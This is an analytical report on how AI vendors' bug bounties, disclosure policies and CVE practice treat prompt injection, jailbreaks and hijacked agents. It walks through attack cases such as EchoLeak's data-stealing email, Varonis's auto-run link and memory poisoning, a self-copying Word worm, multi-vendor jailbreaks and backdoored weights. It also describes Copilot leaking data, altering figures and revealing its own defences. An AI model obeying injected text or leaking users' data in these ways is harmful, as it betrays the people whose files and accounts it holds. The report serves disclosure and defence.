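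The harm test in the third category is broad. "Plausible" suggests that a report can qualify before any real damage occurs, and "material" excludes trivial harm. Unlike Google's rogue-action category, the test does not require the agent to have acted against its own user. OpenAI could therefore pay for a report that its agent will help a user harm someone else, which Google and Microsoft mostly exclude from their bounties.

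### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires a third-party hijack to work at least 50% of the time to qualify. Some threshold is understandable, because a model can respond differently to the same input, and staff need to see an attack work before they can investigate it. Microsoft requires a flaw to be reproducible on the latest version of the product but gives no percentage for prompt injection.

However, a 50% threshold is too strict as a measure of danger. Suppose an injected email hijacks an agent 20% of the time. An attacker who sends it to 1,000 people whose agents read it can expect about 200 victims. An attacker targeting one person can send several versions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.2 and five emails, that is about 67%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, since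 whatever stops one email may also stop the others. Even so, an attack can fall well below OpenAI's threshold and still be worth an attacker's time.

The result also depends on the number of trials, which OpenAI did not specify in its announcement. An attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of working at least five times in ten independent trials, and so appearing to meet the threshold. An attack with a true rate of 60% has about a 17% chance of appearing to miss it. The threshold is more useful for sorting reports than for separating dangerous attacks from harmless ones.

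### Jailbreaks and the private biorisk campaigns

OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its public program for safety reports. Its examples are mild: a model that uses rude language, or one that gives out information easily found with a search engine. The second example again applies the test of capability gain.

Despite the exclusion, OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its listed categories if it leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023, OpenAI excluded model safety as a whole because it was not made up of discrete, fixable bugs. It still uses that criterion, but a finder can now try to show that a particular problem meets it. SecurityWeek reports that the top safety rewards go to reports that include a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations, so finders seeking those rewards do part of the work of finding a remedy.

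OpenAI also runs private bounty campaigns on particular kinds of harm, which researchers must apply to join. One example it gives is biorisk content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, meaning output that could help someone cause biological harm. These campaigns pay for jailbreaks that may produce only text, as Anthropic has also done. Keeping the campaigns private helps stop dangerous instructions from spreading, since a successful report may contain them. But someone who finds such a jailbreak between campaigns has no standing offer of payment.

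### Moving reports between the two programs

OpenAI's safety and security teams sort reports together and may move a report from either program to the other, depending on its scope and which team owns the problem. Reports of flaws that let users reach features, data or functions beyond their permissions belong in the security program. A hijacked agent that leaks its user's files is a borderline case, because the attacker gets data they had no permission to see, but through an agent that did have permission. OpenAI lists this attack under safety.

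The safety heading shows a finder where to send the report, but it leaves open whether the attack is a vulnerability. It could still be one, since a leak of private files plainly harms confidentiality. The finder's reward may depend on what OpenAI's staff decide.

### What the label changes

The gap between possible rewards for security and safety reports grew in November 2026, when OpenAI raised its security bounties. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also added bonuses for good reports and for regular contributors. Pogorelec mentions no matching rise for safety reports, for which SecurityWeek reported a maximum reward of $7,500 in March.

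| Possible route for a report of a hijacked agent | Highest listed reward |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, as inference manipulation | $8,000 |
| Microsoft, as information disclosure | $12,000 |
| OpenAI, safety program | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, security program, critical flaw in a core product | $30,000 |
| OpenAI, security program, exceptional critical flaw | $100,000 before bonuses |

Microsoft's security label is worth surprisingly little. A finder who gets Copilot to reveal someone's data can earn up to $8,000 for a vulnerability, only $500 more than OpenAI's maximum for a safety issue. The label matters far more within OpenAI, where moving a report to the security program could multiply the maximum by four or more. Staff would still have to rate the hijack as critical for it to earn that much, and these figures are all ceilings, so typical payments may be much closer together.

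A security label also makes a public identifier more likely. CPO Magazine's *“SearchLeak” Copilot Vulnerability Chain* reports that Microsoft gave a CVE identifier to SearchLeak, a chain of flaws that let attackers steal data through Copilot, and rated it critical. OpenAI did not mention identifiers when it announced the safety program. The CVE Program's definition doesn't prevent a company from requesting an identifier for a flaw it handles as a safety issue, but a finder has less reason to expect one.

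It is unclear whether a security label makes repairs faster, because there are no comparable dates for OpenAI's safety reports. BeyondMachines dates the report of Reprompt to August 31, 2025, so the patch took 135 days. PromptArmor reported the Copilot Cowork flaw on June 24, 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by August 19, 56 days later. Both flaws threatened other people's data, so a security label evidently does not guarantee a repair within the 90 days that researchers customarily allow.

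A third Copilot case raises the question of what counts as a fix. The researcher Måløy showed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter the figures in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file, which could then infect the next document someone made from it. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* says that Måløy reported the attack on March 6, 2026, and that the original wording stopped working in early April, when Microsoft released a new version of the editing feature. Måløy reworded the prompt and got through again. Microsoft opened a second case the next day and made another fix on July 14. Måløy had agreed to wait 144 days before publishing, but the two fixes still had not closed the underlying flaw, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*.

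Microsoft handled the report through its security process, but blocking one wording did not remove the weakness, which is the difficulty OpenAI described in 2023. People who edit documents with Copilot still need to know that a file from a stranger can change their figures, especially if no complete fix exists. The security process also gave Måløy a case number to reopen and an agreed date for telling the public, which a feedback form would not have done.

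### The three settings under both sets of rules

Microsoft treats the report about the jailbroken chatbot as a content issue. It may investigate if the text is harmful enough and hard enough to find elsewhere, but it assigns no severity and pays no bounty. OpenAI excludes the report from its public program unless the finder can show a direct path to user harm and a discrete fix. If the text concerns biological weapons, a private campaign might pay for the report.

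Both companies accept reports of hijacked agents. Microsoft rates a flaw Critical if an incoming email can make the agent forward private mail without any action by its owner. If the owner has to click something, the rating drops to Important and the maximum bounty for inference manipulation falls from $8,000 to $4,000. OpenAI accepts the report in its safety program if the hijack works at least half the time, and may move it to its security program.

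The two companies' rules differ most when users jailbreak their own mail agent to send threats. Microsoft will probably pay nothing, because the threats harm their recipients without breaching their security, and the attacker has gained no access to another user's data or account. Microsoft could still investigate the threats as content, since its category on inciting violence includes them. Under OpenAI's rules, the threats might well count as plausible and material harm by an agent, but the user needed a jailbreak to produce them, and OpenAI excludes jailbreaks. The wording supports either result. A sensible reading would limit the exclusion to jailbreaks that yield only content, since all of OpenAI's examples are of that kind, but a finder would have to rely on OpenAI's staff to read it that way.

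The answer is clearer for the employee who persuades a company's agent to send mail as the finance director. On Microsoft's scale, the flaw would be Critical because it allows a privileged action on behalf of another user and the director does not have to click anything. OpenAI would direct the report to its security program because the employee has used a function beyond their permissions. Both companies would treat the bypass as a security matter, even if the employee used only a well-worded request.

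## What 264 AI vendors say they will accept

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, University of Edinburgh, 2025) reports that more than a third of 264 AI vendors have no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind, and fewer than a fifth mention AI in their reporting policies. The vendors that do mention AI mostly accept flaws described by the security harm they cause. Very few policies mention jailbreaks, and most of those exclude them. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish unusually detailed rules.

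### How the researchers collected and coded the policies

Many companies advertise AI that plays little part in their products. Piao and colleagues therefore started from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, which its customers use to decide what to buy. They took nine categories, including model providers, code assistants and data science platforms, and merged the entries so that each company appeared once. The sample includes the largest vendors, but the results may not hold for small firms that add someone else's model to a niche product.

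The researchers looked for each company's security.txt file, which lists where to report flaws, and searched the company's site, bounty platforms and the wider web. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%). The other 168 supplied one policy document each. Of all 264 vendors, 40% ran bug bounties and 16% ran disclosure programs without payment, while 21 companies offered only a dedicated email address or similar channel.

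The researchers sorted the 168 documents into 1,011 passages under 15 headings, such as scope, rewards and legal protection. They then took the 48 vendors whose policies mentioned AI and divided the relevant text into 422 units, each expressing one idea. Two of them separately coded the same random sample of 100 units. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

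κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of units on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Their kappa was 0.816, which is high. If chance agreement were 20%, for example, they would have agreed on about 85 of the 100 units. One researcher then coded the rest. The kappa supports the coding of the AI passages but does not measure whether the search missed any policies.

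To track changes, the researchers compared archived copies of the policies and the bounty platforms' change logs. They found 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025. In the earliest, Tripadvisor put its AI product out of scope. They date the next to 2020, when they say Asana began accepting reports of prompt injection. That date is probably wrong, since Willison did not name prompt injection until September 2022, and the paper gives both March and June 2020 for the change. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in the first eight months of 2025. Changes to what vendors accept made up 38% of the total, twice the share of changes to what they exclude.

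### Acceptance depends on how a policy describes the flaw

Piao and colleagues counted how often policies put each type of AI flaw in or out of scope. Vendors describe six of these types by the security goal they break, such as data access and authorization. The table groups those six together and lists some of the others separately.

| Flaw, as the policy describes it | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
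|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of a security goal (six types) | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction (copying a model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting training data) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (made-up facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The percentages here follow from the counts. The paper also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination in places.

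These numbers are small. If two of the eight exclusions of jailbreaking became acceptances, its acceptance rate would rise from 27% to 45%, the same as for harmful output. At most 11 of the 264 vendors mention jailbreaking, so the table is weak evidence of how the others would handle a jailbreak report.

A jailbreak of an agent can also belong in several rows. Suppose a customer persuades a company's support agent to open another customer's records. The finder could report this as a jailbreak, which most of these policies exclude, or as access to another customer's data, which every policy that mentioned data access accepted. The finder would do well to begin the report with the data access.

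Policies that mention AI also tend to give finders more protection. Some 67% of them include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules, compared with 18% of the other policies. They are about twice as likely to commit to a response time (65% against 31%). Companies with well-developed policies are more likely both to mention AI and to make these commitments, so mentioning AI probably isn't the cause. A safe harbour may not help someone who reports a jailbreak if the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope.

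### The reasons vendors give for exclusions

Some vendors explain why they exclude particular AI flaws. Piao and colleagues counted five main reasons, which divide roughly into reasons about impact and reasons about mechanism:

| Stated reason | Count | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrable impact | 8 | Asana excludes issues with no measurable effect on security | Impact |
| Expected behaviour | 7 | Skyscanner regards some issues as acceptable for a language model | Mechanism |
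| Not reproducible | 5 | Meta excludes results that do not recur consistently | Mechanism |
| Low risk | 4 | GitHub accepts a small risk in exchange for usability | Impact |
| Not patchable | 2 | OpenAI says it cannot fix some issues directly | Mechanism |

That makes 12 reasons about impact and 14 about mechanism, but some could fit either category. A vendor that calls a behaviour "expected" may mean that nothing malfunctioned, which is a point about mechanism, or that the behaviour is harmless. Reproducibility is partly about evidence. The counts also cover AI flaws of every kind, including hallucinations, so they can't be used to explain why vendors exclude jailbreaks in particular.

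The argument that nobody can patch a model is the least common reason in the study, although OpenAI and Google both rely on versions of it. Vendors more often say that an issue does no harm or that models simply behave that way.

Vendors also combine the two types of reason. Piao and colleagues identify nine "active supporters", which explicitly invite AI reports and explain how they will judge them. Even when these vendors exclude a type of flaw, they often make exceptions, five for demonstrable harm and four for reproducible attacks or strong proof. Priceline, for instance, reviews AI issues case by case and pays if someone can exploit them "in a meaningful way". Vendors can therefore accept a report that uses an excluded technique if the finder shows real harm.

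### Whether AI flaws need policies of their own

Piao and colleagues offer two readings of their findings. The first, which applies the impact criterion to bounties, is that AI flaws fit into existing policies because a security policy protects certain things, such as users' private data, regardless of the method of attack. On this reading, if an attacker gets the data, the vendor should pay for the report and fix the flaw whether the attack was a prompt injection or an SQL injection.

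They support this reading with the high acceptance rate for flaws described by the security goal they break. Pricing also supports it. Of 33 bug bounties with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 use the same price scale as for other flaws, nine pay more than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four pay less. In one practical example, the coding tool Cursor's policy does not mention AI flaws, but the company patched one in which a prompt injection made its agent run an attacker's code.

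The acceptance rates are weaker evidence than they seem that vendors judge by impact. Vendors can be expected to accept "access to another customer's data" because the phrase describes a harm, while "jailbreak" names a technique that may or may not lead to harm. The same pattern would appear if vendors excluded every jailbreak because of how it works. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to submit harmful agent jailbreaks and see whether vendors accepted them. Technical names do not always lead to exclusion, since data poisoning is nearly always in scope.

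Piao and colleagues also infer that most vendors hold this view, because 216 of the 264 (82%) have no specific rules for AI. But 96 of those 216 have no reporting policy at all, so their lack of AI rules isn't evidence of how they would classify a prompt injection. The other 120 may not have considered the question.

The researchers compare AI models that produce offensive content to spell-checkers. Nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter, so the expectation that a product will prevent harm is new with AI. This is a reasonable argument against calling every offensive reply a vulnerability. It is less persuasive when the developer has trained the model to refuse and advertises the refusals, and it does not cover an agent that sends the letter.

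A competing interpretation is that AI flaws need their own policies because companies repair them differently. Piao and colleagues suggest, as a deliberate simplification, that ordinary bug reports go to software engineers, while AI reports go to data scientists, who may have to retrain the model. Eight vendors in the study, including OpenAI, Dropbox and GitHub, directed AI issues to separate channels that paid nothing. Google, Microsoft and Meta, which handle many reports, had written separate rules for AI. The researchers add that vendors who say they can't fix these flaws directly are admitting that they sell products they may never fully repair.

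The two readings can be reconciled, because a company can judge by impact what counts as a vulnerability and still send AI reports to a specialist team, as Microsoft does with its separate severity table for AI.

### Policies and public incidents

Vendors mostly invite reports of technical attacks, but many publicly recorded AI failures involve discriminatory, toxic or false content. Piao and colleagues took 1,130 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports from journalists, researchers and users, and linked about 320 of them to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content accounted for 26% of these incidents and misinformation for 15%. Together these content safety problems made up 41%, but only about 5% of vendors accepted reports about them.

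The gap is real but hard to interpret. The database depends heavily on news coverage, which is more likely to include a chatbot's false claim than a flaw that a vendor quietly fixes. The entries also end in 2024, before most people had used an agent. And incidents differ from reportable flaws. A pattern of discrimination, for example, may emerge only across thousands of decisions, so a bounty for single findings is badly suited to catching it. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors provide a dedicated way to report such content, monitor the trends and share data with outside researchers, but they do not argue that vendors should put it in scope.

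Vendors also seem to have been slow to adopt research findings. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but the first vendors to put such attacks explicitly in scope, Google and Microsoft, did so only in 2023. The USENIX security conference's summary of the study, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, states only that vendors *may* address AI flaws later. Some vendors may have accepted extraction reports earlier under general rules, and the researchers could not see internal testing or private bounty programs.

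### Newer surveys

The policies in the study predate Google's October 2025 program and OpenAI's March 2026 safety bounty. No newer survey is as broad, but several smaller ones cover the main developers.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares nine developers using evidence up to June 3, 2026. It lists no public bounty program for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Meta's program covers only privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data, and xAI's excludes model behaviour. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak through a private program. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to clear all five questions in a two-month biological-risk challenge. Both required participants to sign non-disclosure agreements.

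Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, likewise found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both are safety researchers who want vendors to do more. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried an informal route, emailing xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. One case does not show how xAI treats all reports, but it illustrates that emailing a vendor's safety address may not get a substantive reply.

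Even experienced finders struggle to tell which reporting route applies. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and found that their scope often remained ambiguous after a careful reading of the documentation. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know some of the channels existed.

Written policies may also understate what vendors accept in practice. In the Edinburgh study, 49 vendors had no AI rules of their own but used bounty platforms whose forms let finders select AI flaws. HackerOne, one of these platforms, counted 1,121 customer programs with AI in scope in 2025, 270% more than a year earlier. HackerOne (2026) said that valid reports of AI flaws had grown by 222% in two years, with misinformation up 455% and leaks of system prompts up 557%. Some customers evidently accept content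 problems that most written policies exclude. However, HackerOne, which sells AI testing, did not give the counts behind these increases in reports, so a rise of 455% could mean only a few reports.

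## CVE identifiers: given to agent products, disputed for models

A company can accept a report, pay the finder and repair the flaw without telling anyone else. A CVE identifier puts the flaw on a public list that records the affected product and the kind of fault. Microsoft has issued identifiers for several attacks that misled the model inside its Copilot assistants. Identifiers for a model alone are more disputed, and some security specialists argue that a model should almost never have one because the real fault is in the product around it.

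### What a CVE record requires

CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and many of them are suppliers that cover their own products. An authority must first decide that a vulnerability exists, which normally requires a security impact. Under the CVE Program's rules, the record must then name at least one affected product and give the vulnerability's type or cause. If the flaw does not become public, the authority must withdraw the identifier.

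Flaws that engineers can fix independently should get separate CVE identifiers. This matters for agents because one weakness in a model can cause harm through several tools, each of which may need its own fix.

Suppliers get the first chance to assign an identifier, but they can't veto one. If a flaw is already public and the supplier declines to assign an identifier or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organization higher up in the program must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it decides that it is, it must direct someone else to assign the identifier. MITRE (2026), the non-profit that serves as the program's secretariat, also assigns identifiers when a supplier has no numbering authority or when someone has validly disputed an authority's decision. Other authorities should agree when a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, but there is no matching rule for a supplier's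 denial.

OpenAI's policy shows why this appeal route could matter. OpenAI is the CVE authority for its own products, and its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally issues no identifiers for flaws on its own servers, unlike flaws in software it distributes. A hijack of an agent running on those servers would therefore usually get no identifier from OpenAI, even if the company handled it as a security vulnerability. The CVE rules forbid authorities from basing an assignment decision solely on the type of technology, such as cloud or AI. OpenAI's policy may comply, because the word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. But once a flaw is public, a finder who disagrees with OpenAI's decision can appeal it.

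### What the program has decided about AI

The rule on types of technology dates from version 4.0 of the CVE rules, in 2024, and the program's podcast, We Speak CVE, discussed it that year. The rule stops an authority from rejecting a report merely because the product uses AI, but it does not settle which kinds of AI behaviour are vulnerabilities.

A working group on AI has tried to fill that gap. According to the security company Zafran, the group formed in August 2024 and took the early view that a prompt injection should generally not receive an identifier if it only gets past detection, but can if it produces a familiar weakness, such as exposed personal data. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for companies releasing AI products. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the group emphasized that most issues arise in applications of models and not in the models themselves,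 a position that leaves some room for identifiers on models.

In 2026 the program's public discussion of AI was mostly about tools that find flaws in software and the resulting flood of reports, which were the subject of a July 30 forum for which more than 700 people registered (CVE Program, 2026). The rules that took effect on August 25 still have no specific test for jailbreaks or prompt injection, so authorities apply the general rules. Under one of these, which favours finders, an authority that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign an identifier so that people can at least discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

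CVE records describe causes using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of types of weakness that includes prompt injection. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of the prompt injection entry kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, places the fault in the way a product builds its prompts, while acknowledging that the model often has no way to tell which instructions are malicious. One CVE record of this type concerns the software development platform GitLab. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, meaning a task or discussion closed to outsiders, and CIRCL lists the versions in which GitLab fixed the flaw.

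### EchoLeak: the routes out of Copilot

EchoLeak, a zero-click attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Copilot could read the victim's email and any files the victim could open. The attacker sent an email that looked like ordinary business text but contained instructions for Copilot. If Copilot retrieved that email while answering a later question from the victim, it could send confidential material from the victim's files or messages to the attacker's server. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025).

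Several safeguards failed together. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions did not flag the email. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed one kind of link, and a browser rule against contacting unknown sites allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could relay the data. Engineers can correct the link filter and the browser rule without changing the model.

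Aim Labs, the research group that found EchoLeak, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on June 11. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly began stripping certain links and embedded images from outside content and added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. These changes are all in the software around the model.

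The public record is much less specific. GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of that record in a database, lists the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, with no version number, and the flaw as "AI command injection". It doesn't mention the link filter, the browser rule or the model. An agent product can therefore receive an identifier without anyone stating publicly which component was at fault.

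The reported changes make it harder to get data out and reduce the amount of hostile text that reaches the model, but they do not enable the model to separate instructions from data. Aim Labs warned that any application that relies on a language model and accepts untrusted input might be open to similar attacks. Aim Labs sells a product against such attacks, but later events support the warning. In June 2026 Microsoft issued CVE-2026-42824 for SearchLeak, which The Next Web traces to three bugs in the same product. This attack began in a new way, with a click on a Microsoft link, but led to the same kind of harm.

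### CVE-2026-24301: a link that ran a prompt

The second case involves the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that opened Copilot and ran the attacker's prompt without asking the victim to confirm. Copilot could then search the accounts the victim had connected to it, including Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar, and send the results to the attacker. In one test it retrieved an email containing a password.

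Varonis also found a way to compromise integrity. If the victim asked Copilot to summarize a malicious web page, the page could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed until the victim deleted them. Changing passwords didn't remove them. Varonis reported its findings in December 2025, and Microsoft released the patches on August 18, 2026. Varonis saw no evidence of real attacks.

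In its advisory, Microsoft attributes the flaw in "Copilot Web" to command injection and scores it 8.8 out of 10. It says that the flaw is fully mitigated, that customers don't need to do anything, and that it published the CVE identifier for transparency. OpenAI would generally not issue an identifier for a flaw like this, because Microsoft made the repair entirely on its own servers.

Microsoft has not revealed what it changed, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. The obvious candidate is the automatic running of prompts, an ordinary web feature that Microsoft could switch off without retraining anything. For the memory attack, Microsoft could require the user's approval before Copilot saves anything. Neither change would stop the model from mistaking a web page's text for instructions. Whether Microsoft also made the model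 harder to mislead is unknown.

Varonis counts three vulnerabilities here, but Microsoft credits a Varonis researcher under one identifier, titled "Information Disclosure". The memory attack doesn't need the malicious link, so it arguably could have had its own identifier. Someone who reads only the advisory's title would have no reason to check Copilot's memory for planted instructions.

The research was the part of this case most like a jailbreak. When Varonis staff asked Copilot how to run a prompt automatically, it answered that this was impossible and explained why. They kept asking follow-up questions until the explanations revealed the feature they needed. Microsoft's advisory covers the resulting attack but not the answers in which Copilot explained its own defences.

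### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends assigning CVEs to products rather than models. NVIDIA, which supplies much of the hardware and software that runs AI models, argues that a model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until a program loads it and connects it to users and data. It concludes that most flaws people attribute to models are in the surrounding program, such as insecure session handling. NVIDIA holds that when a jailbreak succeeds, the model has applied its weights as trained and the application has failed to detect or limit a hostile query.

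NVIDIA proposes two questions for deciding whether a model should get an identifier:

1. Did the model fail at its intended job, and did that failure break a security property such as confidentiality?
2. Would an identifier point users to a problem that only one model has, and that they can repair, or would it just repeat that all models are open to a known kind of attack?

In almost all cases, NVIDIA answers no to both. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. An attacker can send crafted queries through the website to extract secret data one bit at a time, while the database answers every query as designed. The flaw is in the website, which let strangers query the database.

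The answer to the first question depends on what the model is intended to do. If it is only meant to predict text, a jailbroken model has worked as intended. If its developer trained it to refuse certain requests and advertises those refusals, it has failed. Whether that failure violates a security property depends on its impact, just as it would for a fault in a program.

The second question is stricter than the CVE rules, which allow an identifier for a fault that many products share. If a shared component can be used securely, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier. Otherwise, the component's fault gets a single identifier. The database can be used securely, because a website can send it the command and the visitor's input separately. A model offers no such separation, and Reddy and Gujral note that developers can't reliably check natural language against a fixed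 format as they can with database input.

Developers can also use a model securely by limiting what it can do. A mail agent that reads messages from strangers can't leak anything by email if it can't send email, but sending email may be the reason people bought it. NVIDIA's analogy therefore works for products that remain useful under such limits, but is much weaker for others.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. An attacker who adds malicious samples to the training data can give a model a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. NVIDIA accepts that an identifier may be justified in this case because the poisoned weights are a specific file that users can track. However, it thinks controls on where models and data come from are often a better remedy. The CVE rules also permit identifiers for products that someone has modified to be malicious.

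This exception weakens the general argument. A planted phrase that switches off a model's refusals works just like a jailbreak for the person typing it. NVIDIA treats it differently because users could learn from an identifier which file to replace. But the same is true of an accidental jailbreak that affects one release and not the next. The objection then depends on whether an identifier would be useful, which has to be decided case by case.

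### Prompt injection as a delivery route

Joseph Thacker reaches a similar view in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, based on his experience reporting flaws for bounties. He roughly guesses that about 95% of the time, the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after an injection. In his example, an attacker sends a malicious email to an assistant that summarizes mail, in order to steal the summary. The assistant might leak it by loading an image from the attacker's site, sending an email or fetching a web page. The fix for the first leak is to block untrusted images, for the second to require user approval before mail goes out, and for the third to limit which web addresses the assistant may visit.

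If all three reports are titled "prompt injection", the company may treat them as duplicates and pay for one. Thacker says this has cost him and his friends money, so he has a stake in the matter, but the CVE rules support him. The program issues separate identifiers for flaws that can be fixed independently, and engineers can fix each of the three leaks independently. Thacker advises finders to name the harm in the title, for instance "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

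Thacker makes an exception for systems whose only control is the model's judgement. He imagines an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write text into the logs might get it to ignore a real break-in. No change to the surrounding software would prevent this unless a person checked every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the analyst. Thacker concludes that the injection is itself the vulnerability in this case, and that developers can only reduce the risk and accept what remains.

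The CVE rules may lead to the opposite result. They exclude attacks that get past imperfect detection, and since the log analyst is a detection tool, this exclusion probably covers an attacker who merely disguises a break-in. But the rules make an exception for a specific vulnerability in how a supplier has built a detection technique. An instruction that makes the analyst ignore everything could reasonably qualify, because it disables the tool, which is closer to exploiting a flaw in it.

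### Bargury's case against disclosing every injection

Giving an identifier to every successful prompt would produce a very long list. On his blog mbgsec, the security researcher Michael Bargury argues in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* that such a list would also mislead people. Vendors ask finders to report injections privately, then announce fixes. But another prompt will work, often on the same day, so customers believe they are safe when they are not. Måløy's Word attack on Copilot, which still worked after two fixes once it was reworded, supports his argument.

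Bargury would treat injections as the industry treats malware. When researchers find a new virus, they share the news quickly so that others can defend themselves. They don't report it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows, because any computer that can run whatever program its owner chooses can also run a harmful one. He thinks injections should likewise be made public, to demonstrate the risk that a vendor accepted when it made its agent powerful. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can repair.

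EchoLeak fits his exception well. Its finders reported several faults, including a link filter that missed some links and a gap in a browser rule, and Microsoft had time to act before attackers learned of them. Publishing the attack immediately would have exposed customers who could not fix Microsoft's software themselves.

The malware comparison also has weaknesses. Researchers usually share a virus's hash, a short code that identifies the file but can't be used to rebuild it, whereas a prompt is plain text that anyone can copy and use. A company can also add a hash to its own blocklist, but it often can't install a filter inside an agent that runs on the vendor's servers. It might be better to publish what an attack achieved and which powers it relied on, but withhold the wording until the vendor has blocked the attack.

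### The CERT note on a jailbreak of several services

The CERT Coordination Center takes a broader view of what to publish. Its note of April 25, 2025 describes two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on many chat services. The first affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral, and the second affected all but Meta AI. The center had notified most of the companies in March.

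The impact described in the note is a bypass of the services' security and safety guidelines, which an attacker could use to get help with illegal drugs, weapons, phishing emails and malware. The center called the jailbreaks "of low severity on their own" but thought the risk was higher because they worked on so many services. It added that criminals could hide their activity behind a legitimate service. The center thus considered the loss of the safeguard, and the misuse it makes possible, enough to justify a vulnerability note.

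DeepSeek disagreed, replying that this was "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in its architecture, though it promised to keep improving the model's protection. The note lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak, but the note's description includes it among the affected services. The other companies' statements are missing, although the center wrote that various vendors had responded and changed their services.

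In the machine-readable version of the note, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) lists both jailbreaks under one number from its own series, with no CVE identifier. The CVE format would have fitted badly because products that don't share vulnerable code should get separate identifiers. Two jailbreaks across these services could have required up to 15. A single note was a more efficient way to warn the public about a common weakness, but it couldn't be used to identify which version of each service was safe.

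The CERT Coordination Center's earlier note, from January 2025, shows that even a content jailbreak may involve more than the model's failure to refuse. Several times when staff tested that jailbreak, ChatGPT removed their prompt, told them that it violated the usage policies, and then answered it anyway. A check had flagged the request, but the product did not use the result to block the answer. OpenAI could fix that without making the model any better at refusing, so NVIDIA could reasonably call it a flaw in the application.

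### When the refusal is the only control

NVIDIA and Thacker both assume there is usually a faulty component outside the model. An agent with no filter, confirmation step or permission check would test this assumption, because only the model's refusal prevents a harmful action.

Often the flaw is a missing authorization check. For example, an employee might persuade a company's agent to send email as the finance director. The developer gave the agent access to the director's account without making it verify who was asking. A CVE record could name the agent as the product and missing authorization as the cause, and the developer could fix the flaw by adding the check. Relying on the model to refuse was a poor substitute for access control, and the record need not mention that the model failed to refuse.

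Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a set of components for building agents, had a step that asked a person for consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could bypass it. The August 2026 record in GCVE identifies the affected tool and the version to upgrade to, 0.8.5, which is much more useful to users than a warning that models are easy to manipulate.

The argument fails when no ordinary check could stop the misuse. Suppose a user gets their own coding agent to break into a stranger's server. The agent needs network access and permission to run code for its normal work, and a professional tester might issue the same commands with the server owner's consent. A permission system that looks only at the commands would have to allow both the attack and the test, or block both. The developer could restrict the agent to approved servers, but that would rule out much legitimate use. A second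 model that reviews requests would be a separate component to name, but attackers could try to jailbreak it too.

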